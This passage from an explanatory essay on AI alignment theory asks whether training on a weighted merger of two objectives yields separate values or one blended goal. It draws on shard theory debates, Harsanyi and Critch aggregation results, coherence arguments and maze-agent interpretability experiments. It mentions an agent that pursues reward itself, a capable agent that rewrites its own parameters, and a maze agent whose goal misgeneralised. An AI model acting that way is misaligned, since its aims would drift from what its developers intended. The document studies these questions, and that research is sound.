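Chan agreed that an agent doesn't have to aim at its reward, but he thought capable ones often would. Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. On a few simple tasks, an agent can get it by pursuing something that usually comes with it. As the tasks become more varied, fewer of these substitutes work on all of them, and training should favour agents that represent the reward and pursue it directly. If so, the apples-and-water agent would have a single aim, reward, and would value apples and water only as sources of it.

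Turner replies that he expects an agent to form shards for things like diamonds before it understands that it is in training, so a shard for reward can form only later and will be weaker. This argument is less convincing for a language model, which has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, although it may not yet connect that text with its own situation.

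### Separate circuits or one large one

The idea that different rewards strengthen different computations is more doubtful. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* describes an alternative, "one big circuit", in which every reward slightly changes all parts of the network and so the probabilities of all actions. Alternatively, the network might first work out the best action and then promote only that one. Such a network would have no competing values, though it might have competing interpretations of what it sees.

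The evidence available in 2022 was mixed. In the image classifier Inception V1, curve detectors feed fur detectors, which feed dog detectors, and all of these are closely intertwined. Researchers had found circuits in language models that were more independent, such as one that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. But almost nobody had studied the inside of reasonably large networks trained by reinforcement learning, the kind shard theory is about.

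A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* raised a related objection based on how gradient descent works. Turner's story assumes that training builds on the shards that already succeed, but at each neuron, an update strengthens every input that would have contributed to the desired result. A very large network might therefore keep many partial solutions at once, with none of them taking over. The commenter acknowledged that Turner could still be right, because successful subnetworks might take over the neurons of unsuccessful ones early in training and leave them no chance to recover.

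### Which values form, and which survive

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the diamond story in October 2022. He thought the AI would probably end up with goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. He also argued that an AI trained only on diamonds would never learn to think, while rewards for tasks that require thinking would also promote goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

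Turner answered that his tasks do require thinking, since they include chess and difficult mazes, and that each still ends with a diamond. He accepted that other goals would form, but asked why they would replace the diamond goal instead of existing alongside it. Turner and Soares disagree less than it seems about whether a network would have separate parts. Soares doubts that developers can control which values form, but if he is right, a network trained on A and B could contain more values than the two its developers chose.

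Soares also argued that nobody can tell from how strong two values are now which one will survive reflection. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet eventually side with the unease. If merged AIs are similar, a weight of 0.6 on A during training would not guarantee that A has more influence later.

Chan doubted that several values would last even through training. He expected further training to remove unusual values wherever they lower the reward. Shard theory itself includes a mechanism that could reduce the number of values. If a shard for staying healthy steers someone away from sweet shops, the shard for sweets is rarely active and so receives little reward, while the health shard keeps receiving it. In Chan's lottery model, two equally strong shards each control half of the decisions. If one shard's score rises by 3 while the other's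 stays the same, the other's share drops to about 5%. Chan was unsure whether real shards would push each other out like this or gradually merge.

The outcome may also depend on chance. Chan cited small networks trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks do the addition by combining waves of a few frequencies. Networks that differed only in their random starting values used different frequencies, and sometimes a different number of them. Two mergers on identical terms might likewise produce networks that divide up the work differently.

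### Whether the theory predicts anything

Chan could not find a precise definition of a shard, and did not know how he would identify one in a neural network or in himself. Fabien Roger made a similar complaint using AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and includes a neural network that estimates how good a position is. Replacing that network with a set of shards gives something that looks much like shard theory. But neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts anyway, so Roger did not see what calling that part a set of shards predicts beyond what calling it a neural network already does.

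Pope and Turner tried to give an example of something their theory rules out. They wrote that people do not become timid around tall sunflowers, because no history of rewards would produce such a shard. One reader replied that sunflowers resemble other calm and pleasant places, so it is easy to invent a history that would produce one. Until the theory has a measure of which situations count as similar, it is hard to say what it rules out.

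Turner later conceded that it may have been a mistake to call shard theory a theory, because it does not yet make precise predictions. He did offer an informal prediction about an agent trained in mazes whose exit is red and always in the right half. Turner expects the agent to learn both to go right and to go to red things, so that it heads right when it sees nothing red and goes to red squares when it sees them. He has since cited a maze-solving network as evidence that trained agents have several goals that depend on the situation. The prediction would be wrong if the agent searched for the exit everywhere. But an agent with a single score that rewards both redness and being on the right could also behave as Turner expects.

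Critics have also questioned the theory's originality. One reader wrote that almost all of its true claims had already appeared in neuroscience and in work that treats the mind as a group of agents, and that its new claims were mostly confused. This overlap affects who deserves credit, but the older findings can also support the theory. Another reader pointed to research on the lamprey, a fish with a simple brain. Separate regions of its brain promote tracking prey, fleeing and other behaviours. Each region sends a stronger signal when its behaviour better suits the situation, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest signal through and holds back the rest.

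### From brains to networks

The lamprey also shows why conclusions about brains may not carry over to AI. It has a dedicated structure for choosing between behaviours, whereas the apples-and-water agent has only a final step that picks a move. Any more elaborate mechanism would have to develop during training. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* adds that shard theory presupposes rewards for many kinds of objective. Animals have these, but a network merged from two AIs might have only two.

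Pope is more optimistic about the comparison. In the AXRP interview, he argued that what a network learns depends much more on its data than on its design, and that the same is probably true of brains. He described a network that learned to tell whether points lay inside a circle. After training, small changes to its parameters tended to change the circle's radius, not just the answer for one point. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people and networks learn from different data, so by this argument they should turn out differently. Pope partly agreed, but noted that blind and sighted people have much the same values despite their different experience.

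If values behave like the circle, getting one more apple would strengthen the agent's pursuit of apples in general, not just a habit on one board. An apple part could then pass the pursuit test more easily. But a network with a single estimate of how good each move is could generalise just as widely.

Other objections to shard theory concern inheritance. Many human values are partly heritable, and rats short of salt are drawn to signs of very salty water, which is hard to explain by past rewards alone. As Chan observed, AI systems start with much less built in, so the theory could describe them well even if it describes people badly.

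### How close a shard comes to a faction

Shard theory's distinctive prediction for the trade-off test is that the number of drinks the agent will accept for an apple should vary with the situation. The theory also implies that an apple shard would pass the readout test, because the shard depends on a concept of apples in the agent's world model.

It is less clear whether shards would pass the removal test. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* interprets the theory as claiming that shards are fairly separable circuits, which researchers could ablate one at a time. But Pope and Turner define a shard by the rewards that shaped it. Computations shaped by the same rewards could be spread across the network and share neurons with other shards, so removing one shard might damage others.

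Some shards would do better than others on the pursuit test. The baby's reflex of grabbing a visible pouch would fail it. A shard that uses her planning to find juice in unfamiliar places would pass, at least in the situations that activate it. If only a few situations activate the shard, it is a context-dependent goal and not a value-holding component.

Shard theory suggests that shards can be rivals, but doesn't claim this as a general rule. In the AXRP interview, Filan mentioned people who keep Oreo biscuits out of reach because they know they would want to eat them. Pope replied that someone with fixed values for Oreos and fitness would have no reason to do this. On his account, a shard that is active during calm planning steers the person away from seeing the Oreos, which would activate the Oreo shard. The planning shard thus reduces the other's influence, as a faction would. *Shard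 Theory*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, goes further and suggests that some shards in large networks may be sophisticated enough to model as players in negotiation games.

Pope and Turner deny that shards are complete agents with their own models of the world. They estimate that most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Hiding the biscuits also requires a planner that can predict how a future situation will change the person's choices. An agent that only needs to find the nearest apple or water would have little reason to learn to make such predictions.

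### What an agent might later do to itself

A capable agent that could inspect and rewrite its own parameters might remove the divisions that training left, and Turner expects this to happen. The AI in his diamond story sometimes stops to look at nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to get 100 more elsewhere, even though it could have fetched the distant diamonds first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. It therefore changes itself so that its shards no longer interfere with each other, and eventually turns them into one stable utility function. Turner calls this a "values handshake" between shards, by analogy with agreements between separate AIs.

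Dai, who proposed merging AIs in 2008, asked Turner whether agents made of shards would generally end up maximising a utility function. Turner thought many would. He imagined an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs while it works, and so ends up with fewer of both. It would do better by both shards' standards if it changed. But it would adopt a utility function only as a practical rule for making decisions, and would reject one if it foresaw absurd results, such as a universe filled half with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones.

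Dai then asked why the result would not be an explicit utility function that fully represents both values. Such a function would prevent conflicts that the agent had not foreseen and make it easier for the agent to merge with others. He also worried that the shards might not be clever enough to choose a good function, or that competition might force the agent to choose before it was ready.

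## Arguments that training produces a single objective

Shard theory predicts that a network will develop several values. Three arguments support the rival prediction, that it will develop a single blended objective. The first is based on how gradient descent adds up its corrections, the second on the mathematics of efficient compromise, and the third on the disadvantages of internal conflict.

### One correction for two objectives

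When designers train on the merged objective, each step moves the parameters in the direction 0.6∇J_A + 0.4∇J_B. Take a network with just two parameters, and suppose that ∇J_A = (1, 0.5) and ∇J_B = (−1, 1). Raising the first parameter would bring more apples but less water, and raising the second would bring more of both. The direction of the step is

0.6 × (1, 0.5) + 0.4 × (−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.7).

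The first parameter barely changes because the gradients for apples and water push it in opposite directions. That conflict can't be recovered from the combined step, which would have been the same if both gradients had been (0.2, 0.7), or if ∇J_A had been zero and ∇J_B had been (0.5, 1.75).

The argument is that the corrections a network receives during training aren't labeled by objective, so there is no basis for dividing its parameters into a separate part for each objective. Training should therefore produce a single structure that serves the compromise between them.

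Some common methods for training language models lose even more information. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a question, and the training program adds up each answer's rewards. It then computes a training signal for each answer by subtracting the group's average from the answer's total and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. There are six possible pairs of totals, but they produce only two pairs of signals: (−0.71, 0.71) when the totals differ and (0, 0) when they tie. An answer that scores higher than the other on both rewards therefore gets the same signal as one that scores higher on one reward and ties on the other.

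Adding two rewards together can remove everything the network could have learned from a set of three answers. Suppose the first two answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each answer has a total of 1, so the network learns nothing from the case, even though the two rewards differ on every answer. Liu and colleagues propose rescaling each reward separately before adding. Their method distinguishes an answer that earns both rewards from an answer that earns one, but it still gives the network one number per answer.

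A long run of training steps can show which objective the steps came from, even if a single step does not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models with reinforcement learning, points out that different rewards stop providing useful corrections at different times. Once the apples-and-water agent has become as good at finding apples as it can, ∇J_A is close to zero. The step direction is then about 0.4 × (−1, 1) = (−0.4, 0.4), which comes from water alone. Long stretches of training can therefore serve one objective, although the weights on the two objectives never change.

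A more serious objection is that the two objectives may correct different parameters. Gradient descent changes a parameter only to the extent that the parameter affected the result. In the earlier case of apples only on grass and water only on sand, the network might happen to have some neurons that respond to grass and others that respond to sand. A neuron that is inactive on sand gets no correction from water. With one parameter in each group, ∇J_A might be (1, 0) and ∇J_B might be (0, 1), so the direction of the step is (0.6, 0.4). The first number comes entirely from apples and the second entirely from water. Although the sum doesn't record which objective each correction came from, the network's layout keeps the corrections separate in this case.

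*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes small networks that receive two stimuli and a signal indicating which of two contexts applies. Some neurons are active in only one context. When training adjusts all the weights, the number of neurons irrelevant to the task falls, and the two useful populations become more selective.

How much neurons specialise also depends on the network's design. Saha and colleagues examined two kinds of network trained on the same eleven tasks, which differed in the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. For a pair of unrelated tasks, 74% of the neurons in one kind of network specialised in one task or the other, compared with 30% in the other kind. This shows that training on many tasks together can produce specialised neurons, but the tasks are skills, so it does not show that goals separate in the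 same way.

The argument would also wrongly imply that an image classifier can't develop dog detectors. Classifiers do develop them, even though they learn from the summed errors on dogs, cars and everything else, and nothing in the sum identifies which part of a correction came from the dogs.

The gradient argument is correct only in that the update rule does not stop corrections for water from changing an apple part. If apples and water appear together on every board and the same neurons are active for both, the corrections will mix. Founders who alternate between apple episodes and water episodes have less reason to expect this mixing.

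### Efficient compromise and the weighted sum

Another argument for a single objective comes from economics and does not depend on gradient descent. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, John Harsanyi (1955) asked how a group's preferences should relate to those of its members, and concluded that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs.

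His aggregation theorem needs three conditions. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The group ranks gambles by expected utility too. And whenever every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. In the form that Mongin (1994) gives, written here for two members, it follows that

U = aU_A + bU_B + c,

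where a, b and c are constants. If the group also prefers whatever every member prefers, one can choose weights that are not negative.

Because the group is indifferent whenever both members are, its score for a gamble can depend only on their two scores. For anyone who maximises expected utility, a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes scores halfway between them. So whenever each member's score is halfway between its scores for two outcomes, the group's score must also be halfway between its own scores for them. A function with this property for all gambles is a weighted sum of the members' scores plus a constant.

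This argument can't establish that a merged network would have a single utility function, because one of its conditions is that the group already has one.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves a related result without the assumption. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would serve one founder better without serving the other worse. If the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of several policies to follow, then every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities.

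For example, suppose one policy collects 10 apples and no water, another collects 10 drinks and no apples, and a third, mixed policy collects 7 of each. Choosing between the first two by a fair coin toss yields an average of 5 apples and 5 drinks, so both founders prefer the mixed policy. It has the highest weighted sum as long as the weight on apples is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above that, collecting only apples has the highest sum. On a graph of apples against water, coin tosses fill in the straight lines between policies, so the region of achievable results has no dents. Each point on its outer edge therefore lies on a straight line that keeps the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

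The founders still have to bargain over the weights, because efficiency does not determine them. Critch notes that even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is efficient.

Applied to a merger, the argument is that sensible founders want an efficient policy, and that such a policy maximises some weighted sum. The founders would therefore train a network on this sum, and the network would acquire the sum as its objective. These last two steps are both open to doubt.

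Training may not find the best policy for the chosen weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes adding up the rewards as the dominant practical workaround for having several, and lists sensitivity to the rewards' scales and interference between gradients among its drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights are. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one has reached a threshold. The founders could reward water only in episodes with at least five apples, but then they would no longer be training on a weighted sum of A and B.

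The same team trained a language model to solve mathematics problems and keep its answers short. Compared with GRPO, rescaling each reward separately raised accuracy on a competition test by up to 6.3% and kept more answers within the length limit. The GRPO policy was therefore not efficient, since another policy did better on both objectives.

Even perfect training would settle only what the agent does, and networks with different parts can make the same choices.

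### Dividing a cake

The step from efficiency to a weighted sum looks less attractive when both founders value each extra unit as much as the last. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and they build an AI to divide ten cakes between them. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the AI gives all ten to Alice. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all divisions, so a tiny side benefit could lead it to give everything to either of them. No choice of weights makes it prefer an even split. The AI also cannot value fairness between them, because a weighted sum includes only what each of them wants.

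One reply is that real preferences are seldom linear. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to about 6.9 cakes for Alice and 3.1 for Bob. Changing the weights slightly then changes the division slightly.

Another reply is that people whose utility really was linear would not mind the lopsided result. Suppose the AI has one sack of flour, which makes 12 cakes if it goes to whoever lives nearer the mill and 10 if it goes to the other person. Alice and Bob each have an even chance of being nearer. If the AI always splits the flour evenly, each expects 5.5 cakes. If it always gives the whole sack to the nearer person, each expects 6. Before they know who is nearer, both should prefer the second arrangement, although one of them will end up with nothing.

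The founders could also toss a coin to decide whose utility the AI will maximise, which gives each of them an average of five of the original ten cakes. The loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement. The founders can prevent this by tossing the coin before they build the AI and handing over all their resources, as in Dai's proposal. But the resulting AI would have only the winner's objective.

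All these replies assume that the founders know each other's preferences and can judge the bargain in advance. If either founder might lie about their utility function, or if they cannot foresee the decisions the AI will face, they may prefer a procedure to a formula. For example, when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, each can protect their own share without knowing what the other likes. Such a procedure can be inefficient, but some founders may accept that to keep some control.

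This weakens the premise that sensible founders always want an efficient merger, because it gives them a reason to build separate delegates on purpose. It is not a reason to expect ordinary training on a weighted sum to create such delegates.

### Founders who disagree about the facts

Fixed weights fail more clearly when the founders have different beliefs. In another cake problem from Critch, half a cake is worth 20 to each person and a whole cake is worth 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that their robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one.

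Alice and Bob could agree that the robot will always split the cake, which gives each of them 20. Or they could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his. Both prefer this second agreement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry it out. If the weight on Alice is r, giving her the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, the robot gives the cake to Bob when r is below 1/3, splits it when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice when r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two options and could choose between them by colour, but one of the founders would still get no more than 20.

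Critch proved that an efficient policy must evaluate how well an action serves each founder using that founder's own beliefs, and must multiply each founder's weight by the probability that founder gave to what the agent has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to add up to 1, so Alice gets the cake.

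*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer has no bearing on either side's plans, but it matters a great deal to whoever loses the bet.

The same rule applies to apples and water. Suppose A's founder believes it rains on 80% of mornings, B's founder believes it's 40%, and both think each morning is independent of the others. The weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. After one dry morning, they become 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling. The last column below shows where the agent should go when an apple is five steps away and water is two steps away, with the same discount of 0.9 per step as before.

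| Weather so far | Weight on apples | Weight on water | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None seen | 0.60 | 0.40 | Apple |
| One wet morning | 0.75 | 0.25 | Apple |
| Two wet mornings | 0.86 | 0.14 | Apple |
| One dry morning | 0.33 | 0.67 | Water |
| One wet, one dry | 0.50 | 0.50 | Water |
| Two dry mornings | 0.14 | 0.86 | Water |

To follow this policy, the agent has to track what each founder would have predicted and how accurate those predictions have been. If the founders also disagree about where apples and water are likely to be, the agent needs both opinions to plan. This is a reason to expect an efficient merged agent to contain separate information about A and B.

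Critch also proved that a policy is efficient exactly when it is the best policy for a certain single decision problem. In that problem, a coin is tossed before the agent starts. With probability 0.6, the world works as A's founder believes and only apples count, and with probability 0.4, it works as B's founder believes and only water counts. The agent never sees the result, but the weather gives it evidence of it. An agent with one set of beliefs and one utility function would therefore behave just like an agent that keeps two accounts, so keeping separate accounts does not imply having separate values. Critch finds this reading somewhat unnatural because it treats a question about what to value as a question about the facts.

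The hidden coin also suggests a way to train such an agent. Each founder could supply a simulator built on its own beliefs about the world, with apples and water on every board. The agent would spend 60% of episodes in A's simulator, earning reward only for apples, and 40% in B's, earning reward only for water. If the agent were not told which simulator it was in, the best policy would use the weather as a clue and shift its weights as in the table. An agent trained in one world on 0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B would have no reason to learn the founders' forecasts. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent on the shifting-weights principle and studied how it settled such bets.

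If the founders shared their evidence and came to agree, they would assign the same probability to whatever the agent sees. The weights would then stay fixed, and Harsanyi's formula would apply again. Critch's result assumes that the founders keep disagreeing even though each knows what the other believes.

### The cost of internal conflict

The coherence argument starts from the premise that incoherent agents waste resources. An agent is coherent to the extent that its choices fit a single consistent ranking or scoring of outcomes. An incoherent agent might pay a small fee to swap an apple for a drink, another to swap the drink for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It would then have what it started with, but would have lost three fees. *Coherence theorems* formalise this idea by showing that, under various assumptions, a system either maximises some utility function or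 wastes resources.

Divided control can be just as wasteful. Suppose an apple is three steps to the left and water is three steps to the right. One part of the agent seeks the apple, another seeks the water, and they take turns choosing the move. The agent steps left and right forever and gets nothing. An agent that went straight to the apple would earn 0.6 × 0.9³, or about 0.44. Training would strengthen whatever stopped the back-and-forth, so according to this argument, conflict between parts will disappear.

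Training can remove only the waste that occurs during training. If apples and water never appear on the same board, the stalemate doesn't reduce the agent's reward and can last until someone uses the agent on a board with both. Rare conflicts may also survive. If a conflict loses the agent 0.1 of a reward on one board in ten thousand, the average loss is 0.00001 per episode, which random differences between episodes can easily hide. A capable agent might later remove such conflicts itself, as in Turner's "values handshake" between shards, but then the agent's planning would have unified its values, not the training. Experiments are needed to determine how coherent trained agents are in practice.

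Another problem with the argument is that training could remove wasteful conflict between an agent's parts without removing the parts. Suppose the apple part and the water part each rate every move, and the agent takes the move with the highest total. The parts disagree about almost every move, but the agent wastes no moves. If the ratings are accurate and have the agreed weights, the agent already maximises the merged objective, so training has nothing to correct.

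### Committees and markets

Another objection is that an agent can avoid sure losses without having a single utility function. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued this in *Why Subagents?* using a committee that chooses pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee changes its order only if neither member objects, so it keeps whichever pizza it has. Nobody can take the committee's money through a series of trades that ends with its original pizza, because it rejects any trade that leaves either member worse off. But no single score for each pizza describes its choices. If the two pizzas had the same score, adding a small bonus to one of them should persuade the committee to switch, and it does not.

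Wentworth's real-world example is a financial market. Traders exchange goods only when each expects to benefit, so an outsider cannot easily drain the market as a whole. The market's final holdings also depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trades. Two markets that face the same prices can therefore make different choices. An apple part and a water part that trade with each other might behave the same way.

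Wentworth showed that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Being able to represent an agent this way is therefore weak evidence about what is inside it. One commenter on *Why Subagents?* observed that the result depends mostly on requiring unanimity, and that claims about subagents are really claims about a system's internal dynamics.

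Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Nate Soares had persuaded him that the members of such a committee would do better by making a contract, an exchange Soares retold in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth illustrates this with two people, John and David, who share a pizza. They give three of the toppings these scores:

| Topping | John | David |
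|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that on half the evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, so John averages 1.5 and David averages 2. If both give up their vetoes in advance, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so John averages 2 and David averages 2.5. Overall, the contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni and doesn't change how often they eat anchovy.

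If offers of pepperoni were twice as common as offers of anchovy, David would lose too much anchovy under this contract. He could then agree to give up his veto with probability one half, which would again leave the amount of anchovy unchanged. Either way, their joint choices follow a complete ranking, and the committee acts like a single agent. *Why Not Subagents?* adds that the members need not negotiate the contract themselves, because a designer, evolution or gradient descent could make the change for them.

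There are two objections to this conclusion. First, a committee that can see several moves ahead does not need a fixed ranking. If John knows that an offer of pepperoni will follow, he can accept anchovy for now and keep his veto for other occasions. Second, completing a ranking does not always help. Suppose an agent must choose between an apple and a drink. On half the boards, it could later swap the drink for two apples, and on the other half, the apple for two drinks. If the agent cannot tell the boards apart or foresee the later offer, it misses the better deal half the time, whether it always takes the apple, always takes the drink or chooses at random.

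The contract also depends on shared beliefs. If John and David disagree about which offers will come, there may be no probabilities that suit them both. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance might help, which would again produce weights that shift with the evidence.

In a network trained on a weighted sum, vetoes can lose reward even without a circular series of trades, because the merged reward already sets an exchange rate between apples and water. A committee that refuses to trade an apple for two drinks loses 0.2 in reward each time. Training that often offers such swaps should weaken the vetoes, but the coherence argument gives little reason to expect them to disappear if such swaps are rare.

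### Limits that a sum cannot express

Some goals are requirements to meet, so more is not always better. For example, animals have to keep their temperature, salt and water within certain limits. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that such goals can be hard to score with a single expected sum of rewards.

Hamidi and Deacon accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that the number can depend on the situation. The problem arises instead when a goal limits average risk. Suppose apples grow beyond a monster's den. Each trip brings one apple and a 20% chance that the monster catches the agent, and the founders allow an average risk of 10% per day. The best policy is to go on half the days, chosen at random, which brings an average of 0.5 apples a day at an average risk of exactly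 10%.

No score of the form "apples minus k times risk" makes that policy the unique best one. A trip scores 1 − 0.2k and staying at home scores 0, so the agent should go every day if k is below 5 and never go if k is above 5. At exactly 5, all policies score the same. The limit also breaks a standard rule of expected utility, that a random mixture of two options cannot be better than both. Going every day is unacceptable and staying at home brings no apples, but the mixture is better than either.

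This objection applies to mergers whose founders set such limits, for example by agreeing that the AI must keep the average risk to B's property below some level. Training on 0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B sets no such limit. Even when there is a limit, the network doesn't need a separate part to enforce it, because a single planner could calculate how often to take the risk.

### What the arguments establish

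Training does push an agent towards unified behaviour on boards like those it was trained on. An agent that dithers between apples and water, or turns down good swaps, gets less reward than one that weighs them consistently, and further training tends to remove the difference. This pressure is strongest where apples and water often compete on the same board, and weak or absent where they never appear together. It does not determine what the agent will do in situations that training left out.

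The arguments support much weaker conclusions about internal structure. Training on the merged reward works against a part that wastes moves or blocks good trades to protect its own influence, if it does so often enough during training, but not against separate apple and water parts whose ratings add up to the merged score. A network with two such parts could pass the removal test, and its behaviour during training would be indistinguishable from that of a network with one blended objective.

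## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents with more than one goal

The most direct way to find out what joint training produces would be to train one network on a weighted sum of two goals and then try to remove each goal in turn. Several research groups have come close to this experiment with different methods, using small agents in mazes and grid worlds.

### One reward, two aims

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They took the agent from the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where a network with 3.5 million parameters trained on 100,000 mazes and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the cheese. In all of those mazes, the cheese was within a five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

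When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. In training, heading for the top right had always brought the agent close to the cheese, so the reward had never favored one aim over the other.

To find out what determined whether the agent went to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues ran it in 10,000 new mazes. They kept the roughly 5,000 in which the cheese lay outside the old block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what they called the decision square. They then fitted a simple statistical model using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The model's predictions of whether the agent would reach the cheese were 82.4% accurate on mazes not used for fitting,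 compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The greater each of the three distances, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

Cheese is therefore a context-dependent goal for the agent, which does not choose between cheese and corner at random with fixed odds. But a fixed trade-off could produce much the same pattern. The apples-and-water agent also goes for the apple when it is near and the water when the apple is far, even though the values it puts on the two never change.

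The effect of straight-line distance is better evidence that the strength of the goal itself varies. The agent cannot walk through walls, so if it had fixed values and a discount for delay, only the number of steps to the cheese should matter. Mini and colleagues found that the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to the decision square in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of pursuing it, as shard theory would predict.

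This effect is fairly weak, though. The statistical model was still right 81.7% of the time without the straight-line distance to the decision square. Across 13 networks trained with corner blocks of different sizes, the effect went in the expected direction in nine, vanished in three and reversed in one. Straight-line distance and walking distance also tend to rise and fall together, so a network with a single blended objective might use the first as a rough estimate of the second.

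### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and picked out 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was. They then used activation patching to replace the activity in all 11 channels with their activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices mainly through the position of the cheese, but not entirely, because otherwise the second figure would be close to zero.

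As a control, Mini and colleagues did the same with 11 randomly chosen channels. They measured how much the probabilities of the agent's moves shifted, averaged over every open square of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the shift was 1.26% when the cheese positions could differ and 0.88% when they matched. For the random channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%, so it was not larger when the positions could differ. The researchers had expected a wider gap for the cheese channels, but they pointed out that an average over all squares can hide a large change at a few important ones.

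They could also steer the agent by creating a false signal of cheese. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. They measured this by averaging the probability of each correct move along the path to a target. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The agent was harder to steer to targets far from the route to the top right with either edit.

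This partly meets the pursuit test, because the agent found its way to the false cheese by routes that the edit did not specify. But it is unclear whether the channels hold a value or only a location. An agent that cannot see apples will ignore them whatever its objective, and another experiment suggests that something similar happened here. Mini and colleagues computed how the presence of cheese changes the network's activity and subtracted that change. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Often it behaved exactly as it did when they removed the cheese, though in at least one maze it did not.

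The agent's pursuit of the top-right corner was harder to weaken than its pursuit of cheese. The researchers built a "top-right vector", similar to the cheese vector, from pairs of mazes that differed in how far up the right-hand side the agent could get. Adding it drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent go there less. They could therefore weaken the pursuit of cheese while leaving the pursuit of the corner intact, but not the reverse, which is half of a double dissociation. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, each kept its own effect, which surprised them. The edits would probably have interfered with each other if the two goals depended on entirely the same machinery.

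At most, the network contains a partly separable component for cheese alongside some other tendency to go to the top right. Adding the two influences together at each square would explain the agent's choices without any bargaining between them. The agent never had an opportunity to change the balance between its aims, so the experiments did not test for rivalry.

The cheese and the corner are also a poor match for two founders' goals because the corner never had its own reward. The agent learned to seek it because training did not distinguish it from the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt maze in which researchers can adjust how often the two are separated. When its program edits a maze, it moves the cheese to a random square with a chosen probability and otherwise puts it in the top-left corner. With the probability at 10%, the agent sees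 the cheese away from the corner in slightly fewer than one edited maze in ten. The founders of a merged AI could use a similar setting to control how often A and B call for different actions during training.

### Preferences after two rounds of training

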